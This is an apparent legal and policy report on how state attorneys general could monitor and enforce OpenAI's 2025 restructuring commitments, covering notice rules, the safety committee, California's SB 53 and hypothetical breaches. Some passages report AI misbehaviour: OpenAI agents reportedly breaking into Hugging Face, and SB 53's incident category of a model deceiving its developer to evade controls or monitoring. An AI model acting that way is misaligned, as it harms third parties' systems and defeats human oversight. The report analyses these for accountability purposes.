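The list is shorter than the list of steps that need the Foundation's approval. For example, the company needs approval to sell material assets or amend its governance guidelines, but the Foundation can give it without telling the state. If the company sold a large research division, California might learn of it from the news, unless the sale amounted to a change of control.

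Delaware's statement covers the same changes except the headquarters, according to Not For Private Gain's comparison. When it announced the deal, the Delaware Department of Justice described the duty more broadly, as advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". In a dispute, Jennings would have to rely on the statement's narrower wording.

Under paragraph 20, a notice must include all the material facts that the attorney general needs to evaluate the change. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21-day period. The office can also ask for more information, which OpenAI must provide promptly.

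The paragraph takes its filing rules from section 328 of the *California Code of Regulations*, the California Attorney General's rule on notices from charities. A charity submits its notice online and gets an email confirming receipt, but not that the notice is complete. Material facts are those a reasonable person would find important in deciding whether to go ahead, including any opposition the charity knows of or expects. If someone affiliated with the charity might gain financially, the notice must also give the price, the estimated market value, and any alternatives the board rejected and why. That could matter at OpenAI, where several directors run or invest in businesses that deal with the company.

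Under Section 328, charities' notices and the attorney general's replies go in a public file, except for trade secrets and other confidential material. If that rule applied to OpenAI's notices, journalists and advocacy groups could see a proposed change before it happened. OpenAI could argue that the rule does not apply, because the duty to give 21 days' notice comes from the memorandum, not the regulation.

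### A notice sent on a Friday evening

Suppose the Foundation wants to approve a charter amendment that would let outside shareholders elect two of the company's directors. It submits its notice on Friday, December 18, 2026, at 6 p.m. Because notices that arrive after 5 p.m. count as filed on the next business day, this one counts as filed on Monday, December 21. The Foundation may consent 21 days later, on Monday, January 11, 2027, at the earliest. If it had sent the notice two hours earlier, it could have consented on Friday, January 8.

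Christmas and New Year's Day both fall on Fridays, so the attorney general's office has 13 working days before January 11. Its lawyers first have to check that the notice includes the text of the amendment, the board's reasons for it, and the names of any directors who would profit. They may want to hire a bank or a law firm, at the Foundation's expense, and to consult Jennings's staff in Delaware. Then they have to decide whether the amendment is consistent with the directors' duties and with OpenAI's other promises. If they think it is not, and OpenAI will not drop it, they have to draft a lawsuit and ask a judge for a temporary order before the Foundation can act.

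Paragraph 19 gives the state advance notice but no veto. The Foundation can still consent if the office has objected or has not replied by January 11. A California hospital sale cannot proceed without the state's approval, but here OpenAI can proceed if the state does nothing. The notice period is also short, and the office cannot extend it, whereas North Carolina's attorney general could in the Mission Health sale.

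In this example California would also have a claim under paragraph 2, in which OpenAI promises that the Foundation will keep the sole power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI might reply that paragraph 19 would make no sense unless the Foundation could give up that power after proper notice. The state would answer that notice is an extra duty and does not release OpenAI from the promise. The state's reading seems better, but a judge would have to choose between the two within a few days.

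The completeness rule is the office's best protection against running out of time. For example, its lawyers might discover on December 30 that the notice left out a director's financial interest in the amendment. The notice would then be invalid. If the Foundation supplied the missing fact at noon on Wednesday, January 6, the 21 days would start again and it could not consent until January 27.

The memorandum does not set a deadline for rejecting a notice as incomplete or specify who decides if the two sides disagree, so the office should object in writing as soon as it can. A judge might have little sympathy for a state that waited until the twentieth day to object, and in the Verity bankruptcy the court read an attorney general's own filings strictly.

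### What the state learns about the safety committee

Paragraph 9 requires OpenAI to promptly send California's attorney general a copy of the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and of any material amendment to that contract. Paragraph 11 requires the Foundation to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

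The state's lawyers should be able to learn from the contract what "safety and security" covers, which outsiders do not know. It might include only the release of new models, for instance, or also OpenAI's internal testing of them. The memorandum does not similarly require that the attorney general receive the other contract, under which the company gives the Foundation free support.

The advance notice in paragraph 11 is weaker than the notice for corporate changes. It has no minimum period, so a letter sent the day before might be enough. The completeness rule in paragraph 20 covers only the 21-day notices. OpenAI also makes the first judgment about whether a change is material.

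The committee could keep all of its formal authority but stop using it, for example if the Foundation replaced an assertive chair with a timid one or left the committee without staff. OpenAI does not have to tell the state how often the committee meets, what it reads, or when it decides to let a release go ahead.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, has much better access. Under paragraph 10, he may attend the company's board and committee meetings as an observer and receive everything the board regularly gets, along with any other safety information it receives. But this right covers only what reaches the board. If employees noticed a problem and did not report it to the directors, paragraph 10 would not bring it to Kolter, and the state would be even less likely to learn of it.

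In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general not to rely only on OpenAI's own account of its compliance. It wanted them to require written records of the committee's reasons for important decisions, such as releasing a model, made at the time of each decision. The agreements contain no such requirement. Keeping these records would have taken OpenAI little effort and been very useful to the state, because minutes written before a dispute are far more convincing than what directors remember afterward.

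### Which commitments an outsider can check

The table sorts the main commitments by where the evidence is.

| Where the evidence is | Commitment | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Public sources | Both headquarters stay in California | Company addresses |
| Public sources | The company's charter contains the mission and the rule on safety decisions | Certificate of incorporation |
| Public sources | The company publishes the OpenAI Charter and an annual report | OpenAI's website |
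| Public sources | A second director serves on the Foundation's board alone | Lists of both boards |
| Documents and meetings for the state | The safety committee has a contractual right of approval | The contract and its amendments |
| Documents and meetings for the state | The Foundation gives notice of major changes and of changes to the committee's authority | The notices |
| Documents and meetings for the state | OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general's staff | Agendas and notes |
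| Inside OpenAI | Directors consider only the mission on safety issues | Minutes, messages and testimony |
| Inside OpenAI | The safety committee halts a release when it should | Test results and committee papers |
| Inside OpenAI | The company gives the Foundation the support it reasonably needs | Requests and replies |
| Mostly inside OpenAI | Most of the company's directors are independent | The board's findings, and public facts about directors' businesses |

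Only insiders can check the decisions on safety. Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review shows how little outsiders could verify. Of the 20 commitments it assessed, it rated eight "presumed compliant", usually because there was no sign of a breach, and five "compliant" without qualification. One of those five was the committee's power to delay or halt releases. The evidence for it came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Kolter testified in May that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. Without the lawsuit, the public would probably not have known about those requests.

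### Tax, corporate and securities filings

OpenAI also has to disclose information under laws unrelated to the 2025 commitments. As a charity, the Foundation files a public annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service. The return lists its assets and highest-paid staff. The Foundation also reports each year to California's charity registry. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 305*, that report is due four months and 15 days after the accounting year ends, or May 15 for a charity that uses the calendar year.

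These filings could show whether the Foundation had hired anyone to help it oversee the company, or had paid for something the company should have provided for free. But they arrive late. For a charity on the calendar year, a payment made in July 2026 would not appear until May 2027, and an extension could delay that by months.

Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the board's goals, the standards it uses to measure progress, and facts about the results. In those respects the law requires more than paragraph 17 does. But Delaware does not require the company to publish the statement or send it to the attorney general. The Foundation receives the statement as a stockholder, so an attorney general could ask the Foundation for its copy.

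Securities law could eventually require OpenAI to disclose much more. Its shares do not trade publicly, so it does not have to publish the annual and quarterly reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it goes public, it will have to describe its finances, its main risks, and its business with directors and their companies. It will also have to report certain events within four business days, including a change of control or a director's departure. Investors and the federal government can sue over false statements in these filings, which gives a company a strong reason to be accurate.

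These reports would be a free source of evidence for the attorneys general on conflicts of interest and director independence. They would be less helpful on safety, because disclosure under securities law depends on what matters to a reasonable investor, and a risky release that made money might matter much less to investors than to the public.

### California's AI safety law

The most relevant disclosure law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor signed a month before the restructuring closed. Its strictest rules apply to OpenAI and other developers that train the largest AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were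 involved.

Outsiders have checked these publications. In September 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. A similar complaint had followed another release in February.

The law lets each developer write its own framework, provided it covers the required topics, so a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Not For Private Gain makes this criticism of the framework OpenAI published for SB 53 in May 2026. OpenAI's older safety policy calls for outside evaluations, while the new framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

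SB 53 also requires confidential reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

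The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers the following events:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
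- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A serious cyberattack by an AI system can fall outside the reporting duty. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided OpenAI's agents had not crossed the threshold when they broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company then asked California to strengthen the law. OpenAI's proposals included independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

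Even when SB 53 requires a report, it goes to the Office of Emergency Services rather than directly to the attorney general. The office may pass incident reports to other state agencies but does not have to, and it must restrict the reports on internal use to staff who need to see them. The attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties under the law, may therefore not know that a missing report was due.

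The public will see even less, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give lawmakers and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, less than a thousandth of one percent of what OpenAI raised in March 2026. The law may be more useful to the state as a source of evidence. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers that redact a document they publish must keep the full version for five years. An investigator with a subpoena could then compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew.

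SB 53's whistleblower rules are the most direct way to get information about safety decisions. They protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee has reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, the developer may not punish the employee for telling the attorney general. In a lawsuit, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

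A breach of the 2025 commitments is not on that list. Suppose an OpenAI safety researcher heard directors discuss lost revenue before they approved a risky model. The researcher would have the strongest protection if the model also seemed to pose a catastrophic danger. Otherwise they would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law, and argue that the directors had broken the law. Contractors, and employees in unrelated jobs, would also have to rely on the general law.

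Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must report the concerns and the company's responses to its directors at least quarterly. Kolter is entitled to all the safety information the company's board receives, so those reports should also reach the Foundation. The attorney general has clearer authority to demand records from the Foundation than from the company.

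## What an attorney general could ask a court to do after a breach

An attorney general with good evidence of a breach has to choose a legal basis for suing, which affects what a judge can order. California can sue under its memorandum or its charity laws. Delaware's strongest option is to sue the Foundation's directors for failing in their duties. Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit used none of these options.

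### Suing on the California memorandum

The usual remedy for a broken contract is money, but section 3301 of California's Civil Code allows damages only if the loss is clear in its nature and origin. If OpenAI skipped a safety review before a release and nothing went wrong, Californians would have lost a protection, but nobody could say what it was worth. If the release did hurt people, they could measure their losses, but they are not parties to the memorandum.

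This difficulty helps the state ask for something more useful, because when money is inadequate, a judge can order specific performance or issue an injunction against an act that would break a promise. But the order has to tell OpenAI exactly what to do, and section 3390 of the Civil Code rules out specific performance of terms that are too uncertain. A promise to publish a report or give 21 days' notice is certain enough, but the promise to "continue to undertake measures" to protect teenagers probably is not. The company's duty to support the Foundation sounds just as vague, but the Foundation's board has the final say on what support is reasonable, so a judge could order the company to provide the support the board had decided on.

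California generally allows four years to sue on a written contract, so a later attorney general could sue until December 2030 over a breach that occurred in December 2026.

The memorandum also depends on OpenAI having told the truth. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of labor, philanthropic and civic groups, said that evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta. The coalition asked him to revisit the deal and commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets. Its announcement cited text messages about OpenAI's board between Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Microsoft executives, but did not identify a particular false statement to Bonta's office. A court would want evidence of such a statement and proof that the truth could have changed Bonta's decision.

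If the state had that proof, section 1689 of the Civil Code would let it rescind, or cancel, the memorandum. Rescission would free the attorney general to object to the Recapitalization, but it could leave the state worse off, because it would cancel OpenAI's promises along with the state's and would not reverse the deal. An attorney general who wanted to keep those promises could leave the memorandum in force and sue over any losses the deception had caused the Foundation.

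### Using California's charity laws

Charity law protects the Foundation's property whether or not OpenAI has broken a promise in the memorandum. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations argued to Bonta, in their *Petition for Attorney General Action*, that everything the nonprofit owned, including its early research, belonged to a charitable trust, so nobody could lawfully divert it to private profit. They cited two California Supreme Court decisions. *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967) concerned a corporation whose assets were dedicated to charity. Under *In re Los Angeles County Pioneer Society* (1953), a charity that accepts property must use it for the charity's stated purposes, as if the donor had expressly required this.

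The state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act helps the attorney general find out whether a diversion has happened. Under section 12588 of the Government Code, the office can investigate a charity's "transactions and relationships". Before filing a lawsuit, it can order the charity's agents, or any "other person", to testify under oath and produce records. That could include a company executive, but the investigation has to be about whether the charity is carrying out its purposes. Questions about how the Foundation supervised a model's release would easily meet that requirement. OpenAI would have better grounds to resist a broad inquiry into its engineering.

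An attorney general who found a problem could ask a court for an accounting, which would require the Foundation to show what it had owned, given up and received in return. If charitable property had ended up with an insider, a judge could order its return or make the responsible directors repay the loss. Section 5223 of the Corporations Code also lets the attorney general ask a court to remove a charity's director for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty.

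It is uncertain how much of this applies to a Delaware nonprofit, because courts normally leave a corporation's internal affairs to the law of the state where it incorporated. The petitioners accepted that Delaware law governs matters such as bylaws and board meetings, but argued that California has the closer connection to the charitable trust because OpenAI built up its assets there. They relied on *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which an appeals court applied California law to a Delaware company's dispute with its ousted chief executive. If a judge accepted their argument, California could probably demand an accounting or recover assets under its own law. Removing a Foundation director looks much more like an internal matter for Delaware.

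OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) rejected the claim that charitable assets had been diverted. Its lawyers wrote that even if there was a charitable trust, the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its financial stakes in the business, which nobody had taken. The nonprofit had transferred other assets to the business in 2019, but in return for a stake that an independent valuation found fair. The lawyers also argued that the petitioners' cases were different, because the charities in *Lynch* and *Pioneer Society* had allegedly handed property to their own members, who in *Lynch* had paid nothing. They called the petition's "sweeping remedies" unjustified because the underlying claims were unfounded. They reserved the questions of California's authority and which of the two states' laws applied.

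OpenAI's distinction is sound, because a charity may exchange its property for something of equal value. Bonta later agreed not to object to the Recapitalization on the basis that it was financially fair to the Foundation. The petitioners would have a stronger case against a future deal in which the Foundation got too little, for example by selling shares cheaply to an insider.

Charity law also has practical advantages over a contract claim. Section 12596 of the Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue, so a suit over the 2019 transfer could be possible until 2029. Unlike the memorandum, section 12598 lets a court make the defendants, who might include the Foundation, pay the state's legal fees and the cost of its auditors and experts.

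### Suing the directors in Delaware

Jennings would bring her case in the Court of Chancery, where judges who specialize in corporate disputes decide cases without juries. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held a charitable foundation's directors to the standards for corporate directors rather than the stricter ones for trustees, but it recognized that they had a special duty to advance the charity's goals.

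Delaware courts defer to corporate directors' business judgment unless the directors were uninformed, acted in bad faith or had a conflict of interest. An attorney general who argued only that the safety committee had misjudged a risk would therefore lose.

The overlap between the two boards could weaken that deference. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), two directors of a company who also sat on its parent's board used the company's information to help the parent. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they owed full loyalty to both companies, with no "safe harbor". If the Foundation's shared directors approved something that helped the company at the Foundation's expense, a judge might make them prove that it was fair to the Foundation. OpenAI could answer that both organizations have the same mission and usually the same interests. The litigator Tyler Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that large overlaps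 between boards are common in corporate families.

A director's personal finances could also create a conflict of interest. *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, President Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo held stakes. Because a stake does not prove disloyalty, Jennings would have to find out who took part in the decision, what they disclosed, and whether the price was fair. She has clear authority only over the Foundation's directors, so her case would be that they had failed to protect the charity when the company made a bad deal.

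Directors can also breach their duties by failing to monitor the company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a stockholder sued the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak killed three people, alleging that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. OpenAI's directors have a stronger defense because the Foundation has a safety committee that has twice formally asked for a delay. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also testified that its questions had delayed other releases and that it had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain. To win, Jennings would probably need documents showing that the directors had received warnings and knowingly ignored them.

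If she won, the court could block or reverse a decision and order the directors to set up better reporting. She might not recover much money from them, because Delaware lets a corporation's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. Removing a director would take longer. Section 225 of the state's General Corporation Law allows the court to do so after an earlier judgment of disloyalty, but it lets the corporation or its stockholders apply and does not mention the attorney general.

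The most extreme measure is to revoke a corporation's charter, which ends its legal existence. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, pointed out in a letter about an earlier version of OpenAI's plans that Delaware's attorney general may seek this for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of a corporation's powers. A judge seems very unlikely to agree, because revoking the Foundation's charter would destroy the body that controls the company, and revoking the company's would close a business with thousands of employees. A judge who thought the directors had abused their positions could act against them instead.

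### Enforcement by the Foundation

The Foundation could act faster than either state because it can replace the company's directors without going to court. OpenAI told Bonta in its May 2025 letter that the nonprofit would be able to remove them "at any time, for any reason". The Foundation can also sue under its contracts with the company and, as a large stockholder, could sue the directors on the company's behalf.

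Investors would struggle to reverse the Foundation's choices. Removing a director requires a two-thirds vote. At closing, when the Foundation held 26% of the shares, investors would have needed about 90% of the rest. After the March 2026 fundraising, which left the Foundation with an estimated 22.3%, they would need about 86%.

The Foundation's weakness is its own board. If decisions require a simple majority of its 11 directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano would need to persuade four colleagues to discipline a company board they also sit on. Those colleagues might do it after a scandal, but are unlikely to do it over a disputed safety decision they had approved themselves.

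Not For Private Gain argued before the restructuring closed that a controlling shareholder has weaker tools than the old nonprofit, which managed the business directly. Replacing directors is a clumsy way to influence the release of a single model, because the new directors would still have to meet, learn the facts and give instructions, perhaps after the model was already in use.

An attorney general could ask a judge to order the Foundation to leave a particular enforcement decision to Kolter and Christiano, advised by their own lawyers. Delaware boards often hand a decision to a committee of independent directors when the other directors have a conflict of interest. Before Christiano's appointment in September 2026, such a committee could have had only one member.

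### Who else could sue

A Foundation director who disagreed with the majority might try to sue on the charity's behalf. California allows this, but a court might apply Delaware law, which is less favorable to such suits. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director who owned no stock sue on a company's behalf, partly because its stockholders could sue instead. The Foundation has no stockholders, so a director such as Christiano could argue that this reasoning does not apply to it.

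Investors need to hold 2% of the company's stock to sue on its behalf, a stake worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that if the company went public, they would need only 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A few concerned investors could easily reach $2 million.

Donors usually cannot enforce a charity's purposes unless they attached conditions to their gifts. Musk, who gave OpenAI about $44 million in its early years, argued that his donations created a charitable trust. OpenAI disputed this in the case that went to trial in 2026. Bonta also refused Musk the permission a private person needs to sue on a charity's behalf. OpenAI noted in its letter that the refusal had left questions about the nonprofit's tax status to the Internal Revenue Service.

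MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition* reported OpenAI's argument that Musk was trying to take over the attorneys general's job. OpenAI will find it harder to argue later that the two states have no power to enforce, because it has told a judge to leave charity enforcement to them. It could still argue that the power belongs to Delaware rather than California.

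### Why the Recapitalization is hard to undo

Before October 28, 2025, a judge could have protected the old structure by ordering OpenAI to wait. Since then, restoring it would mean replacing the stock held by Microsoft, employees and other investors with the kinds of interests they held before, some of which had capped profits. The judge would also have to deal with the $122 billion the company raised in March 2026, some of which it has presumably spent or committed. OpenAI told Bonta in 2025 that its recent investors had made their funding conditional on a change of structure, so reversing that change might give them claims of their own.

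The law also tends to protect people who pay a fair price in good faith. Critics can reply that investors had plenty of warning. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the day after the closing that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Teri Olle of EyesOnOpenAI warned in May 2026 that the unresolved questions were a potential liability for current and future investors. But investors also knew that two attorneys general had studied the deal and declined to oppose it, and a judge may well think the investors were entitled to rely on that.

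Each new round of investment adds people who had no part in the original deal. Reversing it in 2030 might hurt employees who had borrowed against their shares, or pension funds that had invested years later. Courts can also refuse a remedy if the plaintiff waited too long while others relied on the deal, although they apply this rule less readily to a state.

A week after the closing, Whitmer thought the attorneys general could still try to stop the restructuring if OpenAI did not keep its commitments. They can ask a court to do that, but a judge would probably look for a substitute remedy that left the company intact. Suppose hidden facts showed that the Foundation should have received 30% of the company rather than 26%. At the closing valuation of about $500 billion, that difference was worth about $20 billion, and a judge could order the company to make it up in shares or cash. If the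 problem was control rather than price, the judge could require more directors who served only on the Foundation's board.

### Hypothetical breach: a missing annual report

If the company published no report in 2027 on its progress toward the mission, it would breach paragraph 17 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, which requires one at least annually. The state would need little evidence beyond OpenAI's website and its replies to letters asking for the report. The attorney general would sue in San Francisco Superior Court and ask for an order to publish the report by a fixed date.

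OpenAI's main legal defense would be that the company never signed the memorandum. A judge could still order the Foundation, which did sign, to use its control of the company to get the report published. OpenAI might also argue that its safety papers and blog posts from that year together were the report.

OpenAI would probably publish a report before the hearing, and the two sides would then argue about whether it was good enough. A report that left out a major safety failure would arguably not "demonstrate" progress toward making AGI benefit humanity. But a judge would be reluctant to dictate what the report must cover. The state might get a second, somewhat fuller report that still lacked most of the detail outside groups want about the safety committee.

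### Hypothetical breach: a release that the safety committee had forbidden

If the Safety and Security Committee told the company to hold back a model until engineers fixed a weakness, and the company released it anyway, the relevant clauses would be paragraph 11, on halting releases, and paragraph 9, on the committee's contractual right of approval.

In this case, the state would need the committee's written decision, proof that the company received it, and the contract, which California should already have. It would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin doubted that judges could easily decide what is reasonable in AI safety. Whitmer replied that courts regularly handle patent disputes over very complicated technology. A clear instruction from the committee would spare the judge most of the work of deciding what is reasonable.

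California could sue in San Francisco to enforce the memorandum, and Jennings could ask the Court of Chancery to make the Foundation's directors enforce their own committee's decision. Either court could issue a temporary order within days, most likely one suspending access to the model until the committee approved it or the judge held a fuller hearing. This would work if the model ran only on OpenAI's servers, but if people had downloaded its weights, no court could get the copies back. If a state sued after several months, when many businesses depended on the model, a judge might leave it running and order the company to make the fix and pay for outside testing.

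OpenAI's best defense would be that the committee had never forbidden the release. In his testimony, Kolter distinguished formal requests for a delay from questions that happened to cause one, and an email asking for more test results is not an order to stop. OpenAI could also argue that the weakness was outside the contract's definition of safety and security. If the committee had approved the release afterward, even under pressure, the state would have a much harder case, because it would have to show that the members had been disloyal or acted in bad faith.

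### Hypothetical breach: Class N rights reduced without notice

Suppose the company amends its charter so that investors can elect two of its directors, and the attorneys general learn of it only from Delaware's public records. The relevant clauses are paragraph 19, on notice, and paragraph 2, on the Foundation's sole power to appoint directors. A certified copy of the amendment would prove the change, and the state's files would show that no notice had arrived.

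The remedy would depend on whether the Foundation had consented. If it had not, the amendment would probably be invalid, because section 242 of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives a class of shares a vote on changes that harm its rights. The Court of Chancery could cancel the amendment and any election held under it. If the Foundation had consented without telling the states, the amendment might be valid under corporate law, but the Foundation would have broken the memorandum. California could ask the San Francisco court to suspend the amendment and give the state the 21 days it had missed. The state would have to act before the new directors took office or anyone bought shares because of the new voting right.

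Paragraph 19 covers any amendment that removes the Foundation's "sole right" to appoint directors, and it requires materiality only for other reductions in the Foundation's rights. OpenAI's defense should therefore fail if it argues that the change was not material because the Foundation would still choose most of the board.

A subtler amendment would be harder to challenge. Suppose it let investors remove directors by a simple majority instead of two-thirds. The Foundation alone would still appoint directors, so OpenAI could say nothing important had changed. But if the Foundation held 22.3% of the stock, investors could remove one of its appointees with about 64% of the other shares, rather than 86%. The state would have to persuade a judge that this difference was material.

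## The first nine months, October 2025 to July 2026

Between the closing in October 2025 and the middle of July 2026, no obvious breach, such as a missing report or a defied safety committee, came to light. But outsiders had little information, because the company had not yet published its first report on the mission and its meetings with the attorneys general's staff were private. To judge whether OpenAI was keeping its promises, they had to rely on tax forms, safety documents, news reports and, in the spring, a federal trial.

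### Five indicators

In a November 2025 statement, the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain proposed five indicators for judging over the following year whether OpenAI was using its new structure to serve its mission. One of the statement's four signers, Page Hedley, worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018.

| Indicator | Public evidence by the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors who sit on both boards take their two sets of duties seriously | OpenAI had not described how they handle conflicts, or whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers |
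| The Foundation appoints a new, independent director with relevant expertise | Not yet; the two directors who joined in July sit on both boards |
| The Foundation appoints an independent and qualified chief executive | No appointment |
| The Safety and Security Committee gets substantial resources | No sign of staff working for the committee |
| OpenAI tells the public more | The 2024 document defining the committee's powers was still unpublished |

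Most of these go further than the 2025 commitments. Only the new director roughly matches a promise that had a deadline, and OpenAI met that deadline in September. The commitments do not require the Foundation to have a chief executive, so leaving the post empty does not breach them. But without one, the committee has no full-time leader who could press the company for help.

The indicator about resources is closer to a legal duty, because the company must supply whatever staff and support the Foundation reasonably needs. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the closing. They included Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, to lead AI resilience grants, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced grantmaker, to lead health work. The Foundation also planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. In its September review, Not For Private Gain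 found no public evidence that any of the Foundation's staff worked on overseeing the company, and rated the promise of support "potentially noncompliant". That rating may be too harsh, because the Foundation's board decides what support is reasonable. If the directors never asked for safety staff, the company has arguably not refused them anything, and the fault would lie with the directors.

The coalition also wanted OpenAI to publish the terms of the Foundation's warrant. It feared that the warrant, which depends on a tenfold rise in the share price, would give the Foundation a reason to favor speed and might bias the safety committee's decisions about releases.

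### The word "safely" in a tax form

Early in 2026, the academic Alnoor Ebrahim noticed that the mission statement on the Foundation's annual tax return, Form 990, had changed. On its forms for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI had described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On the 2024 form, filed in late 2025, the mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that every earlier filing had included the word "safely". *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October by the advocacy coalition EyesOnOpenAI, cites the change as evidence that OpenAI "quietly" dropped safety from its mission.

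This is a weak claim of breach under paragraph 3 of the California memorandum, which requires the company's mission to be identical to the Foundation's, and the Foundation's to stay the same through the Recapitalization. The protected mission is the one in the certificate of incorporation, which a charity does not amend by describing itself differently on a tax form. OpenAI had reworded that description six times in nine years, by Fortune's count. The new wording also matches the mission that both attorneys general accepted. Even Not For Private Gain, which is usually critical of OpenAI, rated it "compliant" on paragraph 3. The OpenAI Charter, which the company must keep published, still lists long-term safety among its principles.

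In its old forms, OpenAI told the tax authorities and the public for years that it meant to build AI safely and free of financial pressure. If the directors ever argued that the mission allowed them to give safety little weight, an attorney general could still use those forms in court as evidence of how OpenAI had understood its purpose.

### The February complaint under SB 53

California's AI safety law had been in force for about a month when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. The framework calls for extra safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

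The Midas Project, an advocacy group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, violating its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. The company said a model needed the safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable substitutes.

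The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. Calvin also signed Not For Private Gain's reports, which rely partly on the Midas Project's research into directors' conflicts of interest. The people checking OpenAI from outside are therefore a small, connected group, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

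A judge might hesitate to fine a company over a sentence that can reasonably be read two ways. But OpenAI wrote the sentence and could have clarified it before the release, instead of in the safety report that accompanied the release. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The dispute over wording should have mattered less, because the 2025 commitments let the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require safeguards even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit a release. In the statement Nolan quoted, OpenAI cited the judgment of its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, and did not mention the committee. California's lawyers could have asked at their next quarterly meeting whether the committee had considered the model.

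### Two safety frameworks

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The Preparedness Framework remained in effect. Not For Private Gain compared the two and called the new one "watered-down".

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
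|---|---|---|
| Models with critical capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research | OpenAI stops further development | No matching commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Judging risks and safeguards | Responsibility of the Safety Advisory Group | No matching assignment |
| Models in use only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly outside its scope |

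In February the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53. Since May, OpenAI can argue that only the narrower document is binding, and that it faces no penalty for breaking promises found only in the Preparedness Framework. The narrower document's omissions are large, though a shorter list of promises can be worth more if they are firmer. The gap in its coverage of internal models mattered within weeks, because the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

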